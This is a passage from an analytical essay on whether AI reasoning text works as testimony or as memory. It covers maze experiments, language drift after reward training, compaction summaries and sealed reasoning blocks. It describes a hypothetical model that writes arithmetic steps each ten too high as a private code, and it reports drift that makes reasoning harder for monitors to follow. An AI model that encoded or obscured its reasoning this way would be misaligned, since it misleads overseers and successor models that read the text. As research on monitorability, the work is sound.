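The text may also help without carrying any content. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm exploring it square by square, and the path. For some networks, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

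The networks trained on correct records solved 79.9% of new mazes, those trained on shuffled records solved 83.3%, and those trained without records solved 10.0%. The networks trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were given, even when their path was right.

In training, a shuffled record held no information about its maze, so training did not reward the networks for storing anything about the maze there. The records they wrote were therefore neither good testimony nor useful memory, and it is unclear why writing them helped. Extra tokens give a network more computation, but Mouseli and Moayedi's row of dots performed far worse than real reasoning. The shuffled records may have taught the networks something general about mazes.

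Valmeekam and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. In one group of networks that had learned from correct records, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of correct paths with a fully valid record fell from 81% to 43%. Their standard is strict, since one illegal step invalidates a record of thousands of tokens. Still, a developer who tracked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that the records were getting worse.

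### Numbers with ten added

A text can also be false and carry exactly what its author needs. One example is the coded program that Levy and colleagues imagine, which adds ten to each Catalan number it writes. To get the next Catalan number, one multiplies the first number so far by the last, the second by the second-last, and so on, and adds the results. After 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 comes

1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

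The coded program writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and correctly reports 42. Someone who took the first five numbers at face value and applied the same rule would get 1,002.

A model could in principle multiply 47 by 86 by writing "47 × 80 = 3770", "47 × 6 = 292" and "total 4052", each 10 too high, and then giving the correct answer, 4042. The 292 would not be a mistake, because the line, working as memory, would preserve the correct product, 282, along with its warrant. But the line is false as testimony, and a second model that accepted both products would get 4062. This case differs from Lackey's example of the teacher Stella, whose statements are true although she does not believe them.

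The code is private only in a weak sense, since one sentence would explain it and a reader who knew the Catalan numbers would soon guess it. But it works only if the writer and the reader use the same conventions. If developers replaced the program halfway through with a successor that read numbers literally, the old notes would mislead the successor. The relay experiments suggest that the open models tested don't rely heavily on such codes, since other models could use so much of their text.

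### Text that people cannot follow

Some reasoning text has become hard to read. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, found during an evaluation by the research organisation METR, that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." They also cite a 2025 study in which Jose removed the unreadable parts of models' reasoning and found that the models did considerably worse. The unreadable parts may have helped the models, but removing them also leaves a model with text it would not have written, which could itself hurt performance.

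Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school maths, either by imitating written solutions or by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Other small models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation. This was also true when the reader was another copy of the same model that had gone through the same training with different random choices. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed each copy's reasoning text in a different way, making it slightly harder for others to follow.

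Qwen was the exception. Outside readers followed its two kinds of reasoning about equally well, and its reward-trained copies read one another better. Before training, Qwen already answered about 61% of the problems correctly, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of reasoning. Their inference is plausible, but it rests on three models and one set of problems.

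In apparent contrast, Pal and colleagues found that after reward training on the clinical questions, two small models wrote reasoning that brought other models into agreement more often. The average rose from 0.11 to 0.39 for one and from 0.25 to 0.46 for the other. But they compared each model with itself before training, whereas Sullivan and Koller compared reward training with imitation. Reward training could make a model's text easier to follow than it was before, but harder to follow than imitation training would have made it.

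Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and they take this to mean that more capable models will be harder to monitor. The proof shows less than that, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose that 1% of human solutions to 47 × 6 end in 292, and that a model writes the same reasoning as people do but gives 292 a probability of e. The wrong answer then adds

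0.01 × ln(0.01 / e)

to the measure. This is about 0.09 when e is one in a million, and it grows without limit as e approaches zero. A model could write perfect English, never get the product wrong, and still count as having drifted infinitely far.

They accept that the reasoning itself need not change. They reply that if a model wrote typical human reasoning on problems most people get wrong, and then gave right answers, it would have changed what the words meant. But a model that gets these problems right could instead write the kind of reasoning written by the few people who get them right.

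### Summaries and notes

When a session gets too long for the model's length limit, coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have the model summarise it and then continue from the summary, a process called compaction. In advice published in 2025, Anthropic's engineers recommended keeping decisions and unsolved problems and dropping bulky tool output.

Once compaction has replaced the reasoning text with a summary, the model can no longer rebuild the activations behind "47 × 6 = 282", as it normally could. If the summary contains only the product, the model is in the position of someone reading an old diary. If the working also contained a slip, the model has lost a reason to doubt the product, as Nora has.

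The model that writes the summary still has the working, so it can check the results. In the earlier example, 950 of 1,000 products were right, and of the 950 products whose working had no visible slip, 940 were right. If a model copies 20 such results into a summary unchecked, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. If it includes only results whose working has no visible slip, the chance is about 0.81. The two summaries could look identical, so the next session depends on how carefully someone else checked, as a hearer normally does.

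Agents also leave notes in files. In a 2025 account of coding agents that work for many hours, Anthropic's engineers described a progress file that each new session reads at the start and updates before it ends. An agent can record its grounds as well as its conclusions, as Barnett's Otto did when he wrote down who had told him the museum's address. A session that reads only "Login page finished" has to take the claim on trust, but one that reads "Login page finished, test 14 passes" can rerun the test. The test then supports the conclusion directly, and the note matters only because it points to the test, as Ruth's card did when it named the paper mill.

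A session can also pick up a note that belongs to another task, and models differ greatly in how they handle stray text. Li and Goyal took maths problems that all 15 of their models reliably solved, and inserted part of each model's own reasoning about a different problem. The models still solved 75% of the problems on average. AM-Thinking-32B, the best solver on ordinary tests, solved only 33%, while the small Qwen3-1.7B solved 98%. Because the inserted text was in each model's own style, the models could not use style to tell that it was misplaced.

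### Reasoning that comes back sealed

A model often pauses to use a tool, such as a web search. The developer's program runs the search and sends the conversation back so the model can continue. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic asked developers to return the model's reasoning unchanged. Each block of reasoning carried a cryptographic signature, and Anthropic's servers rejected altered blocks. OpenAI let developers receive reasoning in encrypted form and send it back unread.

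Developers who use these services usually see at most a summary of the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude and Gemini out of their tests for this reason, so their results cover only open models. In an open model, the same text informs people and goes back to the model. With these services, people get the summary, which they can take as testimony about how the model reached its answer, while the sealed original goes back to the model to use as notes.

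A server that checks signatures can refuse a 292 that a user inserted, which no later pass could detect from the inside. The server works like a librarian who hands Ruth only the cards she wrote. Ruth may then treat every card as hers without examining the handwriting, which is close to the default that Burge's reasoner has. The check covers only who wrote the text, so a 292 that the model wrote by mistake passes it.

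When all the reasoning comes back to the same model, the later passes can rebuild the same activations, so a pause doesn't change the information available to them. They lose some of that information if the software drops the reasoning from earlier turns and keeps only the answers, as both companies described in 2025 for at least some of their models. If a user asks such a model how it got 4042, it has the answer but not the working, so it has to come up with a new explanation, which may not match how it produced the answer.
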